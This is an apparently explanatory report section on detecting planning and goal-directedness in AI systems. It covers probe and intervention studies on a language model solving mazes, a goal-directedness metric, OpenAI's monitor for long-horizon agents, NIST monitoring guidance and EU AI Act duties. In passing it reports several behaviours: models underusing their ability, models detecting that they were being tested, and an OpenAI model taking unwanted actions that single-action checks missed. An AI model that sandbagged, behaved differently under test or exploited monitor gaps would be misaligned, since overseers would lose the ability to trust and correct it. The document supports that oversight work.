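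*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why both requirements matter. The researchers had the open language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through small mazes given as text, and trained decoders to predict its next ten moves from its activations at three positions. Each decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its earlier answers to guess later ones. The researchers trained the decoders on 3,000 walks and tested them on 300.

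The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model had written any reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. But it predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of walks from the earlier activations, and less often from the later ones. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations represent from the wider route to the immediate step. An operator who probes only at the moment of action could therefore miss most of a plan that the model represented earlier.

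The baseline in this study was random guessing among four directions, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. This is a low baseline because people and programs tend to move in straight stretches, which a decoder could exploit. If each move had a 70% chance of repeating the last one, then guessing the first direction at random and repeating it would get five moves right 6% of the time. (The 70% is made up, but it doesn't seem too high for a small maze.) The researchers compared decoders of different sizes, and the largest was not consistently the best, which counts against the decoder solving the maze itself. A decoder trained on the raw maze would still be a better baseline than random guessing.

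The interventions mostly failed. Copying activations from a maze with a different start or goal changed the model's moves only when the researchers copied every layer at once, either at the maze's positions or just before the model gave its move. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had found their information had no effect. Copying every layer at the maze's positions is close to showing the model a different maze, so its effect is weak evidence about whether the model stores a plan. From results like these, an operator could conclude that the model carries some information about its coming moves, but couldn't tell whether it uses that information in the form the probes detected.

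### Comparing one version with another

Every score from these checks depends on the test's design, so a single score is hard to interpret. The difference between two versions' scores on the same test is easier to interpret. To measure it, the operator keeps the old version and runs both on the same cases.

An update often changes several things at once. If a supplier delivers new weights and a new sensor together, the operator can find out which one caused the difference by running the new weights with the old sensor and, if the old weights accept the new sensor's data, the old weights with the new sensor. For the probe check, the operator should train a new probe for each version, since an old probe may fail on new weights merely because the network now stores the same information in a different form.

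Small tests mislead easily. Suppose the old version accepts an immediate loss in 20 of 100 cases and the new one in 30 of 100. The standard error of that 10-point difference is about 6 points, so chance could well account for it. With 400 cases for each version, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and the same difference would be hard to dismiss. Running many checks also makes false alarms more likely. If an operator runs five independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 23% of harmless updates will trigger at least one.

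It seems sensible to run the lead-time test continuously and the others at each release, and to save interventions for when the results of several checks change together. The operator can stop any continued learning and go back to the saved version until it has an explanation.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to measure a broader property than look-ahead. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their aim is to separate how hard a system tries from how able it is. For an agent with policy $\pi$ and capability $c$ on a task with return $R$, the score is

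$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{best with } c}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it doesn't solve the task perfectly.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with some error each time. With three blocks to choose from, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the best pair 16.25 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skill, if it used it fully, would give towers of 16.1 cm, but its actual towers average 15.55 cm. Its score is then 0.55 divided by 1.1, or 0.5. (The two figures for the model are invented.)

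The researchers can't observe what a model would achieve with full effort, so they estimate it from parts of the task. They ask the model only to measure a block, then use its errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. In spring 2025, they tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all eight took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

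Goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement, which lowered its score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so Everitt and colleagues think goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

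The method assumes that models use more of their ability on small tasks than on large ones. A model that underused its ability on both would get too high a score. The results also describe models that are now well over a year old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies.

The main difficulty in using a goal-directedness score for detection is that it doesn't measure whether a system looks ahead. A thermostat that reliably does the little it can do would score 1, though it only reacts. Leela looks ahead, but would score below 1 on puzzles where it sometimes finds a winning line and then plays something safer. A rise in the score is still worth noticing. If a new version does much better on a whole task but no better on any of its parts, it has become better at combining them. Possible reasons include planning and remembering the instructions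 for longer.

Arghal and colleagues combine this kind of behavioural measure with evidence from the model's activations. In their mazes, the model's moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and denser, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. The model always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. It also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and when two routes were equally short and one held a useless key, it collected that key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training. Such an association can produce behaviour that looks like pursuit of a goal.

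The researchers then tested whether the model's wrong moves were consistent with its internal map of the maze. A probe decoded a rough map from the activations, with about 70% of squares correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this to mean that many failures come from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how often random moves would be right on the decoded map. In an open maze, two of the four directions usually shorten the route, so even a random move will often be right on some map. The real maze also explained the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map. The decoded map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also made more moves count as right.

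### The objection that none of this is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their running example is a mouse looking for cheese. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and cheese tomorrow may or may not satisfy it. Each possibility is a different goal, and the same walk through the maze may fit all of them. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so a measure based on optimal behaviour can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that isn't.

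The same problem occurs in heating. A controller that keeps the room at 20 degrees and one that keeps the thermometer at 20 degrees behave identically until a nearby lamp warms the thermometer. An operator can use a lamp to tell them apart, but only if they think of that test.

The problem is harder with more than one agent. If two mice are in the maze, what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. Formal models of a single agent no longer fit, and more general models quickly become too large to compute.

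In their view, looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either. Two systems could pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. This is a fair warning about reading goals from raw weights, but weaker evidence against probes on activations, which researchers usually train separately for each network. In Sokoban, researchers used such probes to find paths that they could change to redirect the agent.

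The objection is persuasive about what a score means, because a score shows how well one formal description fits a system, and a different description might fit as well. It is weaker as an objection to comparing versions of a system. If a controller accepted an immediate loss in 20% of test cases before an update and 60% after it, its behaviour in the tests has changed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with several agents, though they concede that the simulation may not match real use. Fixed tests share this weakness. Everitt and colleagues' score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so it would not detect stronger pursuit of some other goal.

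The wider vocabulary for describing agents doesn't help much either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of "agent" and treat goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions, along with autonomy, learning, interaction with an environment and consistency over time. They describe an older distinction between reactive designs, which follow condition-action rules, and deliberative ones, which reason over an internal representation of the world. That distinction is based on how engineers built a system, so it can't classify a trained network whose internal workings nobody chose.

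### Monitoring agents trained for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of monitoring forward-looking behaviour in use. It describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. Developers train such agents to pursue a result through many steps, so looking ahead is expected and is no evidence that a system trained only to hold a quantity steady would start to plan. But operators of both kinds of system face a similar problem, because the behaviour that matters extends over many actions.

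During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access. OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time. Steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve, so the company added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

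OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and gave users a better view of what the model had done. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training for this helped the model follow them for longer. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

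This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The replay probably overstates how well the safeguards work, since the company designed them after seeing those incidents. The model also behaves somewhat randomly, so a replay may not reproduce the original action. Even so, other operators, including those who run much simpler systems, could replay recorded incidents on a new version.

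OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its safeguards cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less often. False alarms are a serious problem when bad sessions are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 sessions go wrong, a monitor that catches nine of them but also pauses 2% of the rest will pause about 200 harmless sessions, and only about 4% of its alarms will be real. Users who see that many false alarms may start to approve every session without looking.

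### Official guidance

Operators still have little general guidance on monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It concludes that good practice, tested methods and even shared terms are at an early stage. It identifies gaps but doesn't tell operators how to fill them.

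It does explain why testing before release isn't enough. Developers mostly run those tests in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that someone was testing them. The document sorts monitoring into six kinds:

- *Functionality*: whether the system still works as intended.
- *Operational*: whether the service runs consistently.
- *Human factors*: whether people find the system clear and its quality good.
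- *Security*: whether it withstands attack and misuse.
- *Compliance*: whether it follows the rules that apply to it.
- *Large-scale impacts*: whether it benefits people more widely.

The checks in this section mostly belong to functionality monitoring. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift (a gradual change in a system's inputs or outputs) as a challenge in this area, and they treat how often to monitor as an open question. Operators usually look for drift because they fear that a system is getting worse. A heating controller that had learned to plan would probably make rooms more comfortable and reduce bills, so an alarm triggered only by worse performance would not go off.

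### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor some systems after sale. It defines this *post-market monitoring* as collecting and reviewing experience from the use of their systems to find out whether they need to take immediate corrective or preventive action. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, includes this definition and the changes that took effect in July 2026. A *provider* develops the system or sells it under its own name. The act calls a company that only runs the system a *deployer*.

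Most heating controllers, such as those that keep a living room comfortable, probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III lists safety components in the supply of heating, water, gas or electricity as high-risk, so a component that prevents dangerous pressure in a city's heating network could qualify.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the main requirements for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, and describes a grace period for some systems already on the market.

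The starting date for post-market monitoring is less clear. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert policy tracker, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for certain high-risk systems in regulated products. The delay covers only Chapter III of the act, and the monitoring duty is in a different chapter. But Chapter III also contains the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, which doesn't apply to these products until 2028. Until the authorities or a court resolve this, a provider of such products can't safely assume that it has until 2028 to start monitoring.

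The monitoring requirements may also be looser than in the original act. According to a summary from the Council of the EU, the proposed changes include removing the prescribed standard monitoring plan to give providers more flexibility. A provider could then include checks for look-ahead, but wouldn't have to.

An unexpected ability could also count as a *substantial modification* under the act. This is a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Providers can describe planned changes in their technical documentation, which is useful for a controller that keeps learning. If such a controller began to plan, its provider would have to judge whether this affected compliance or changed the purpose. It might do neither if the controller still only heated the building.
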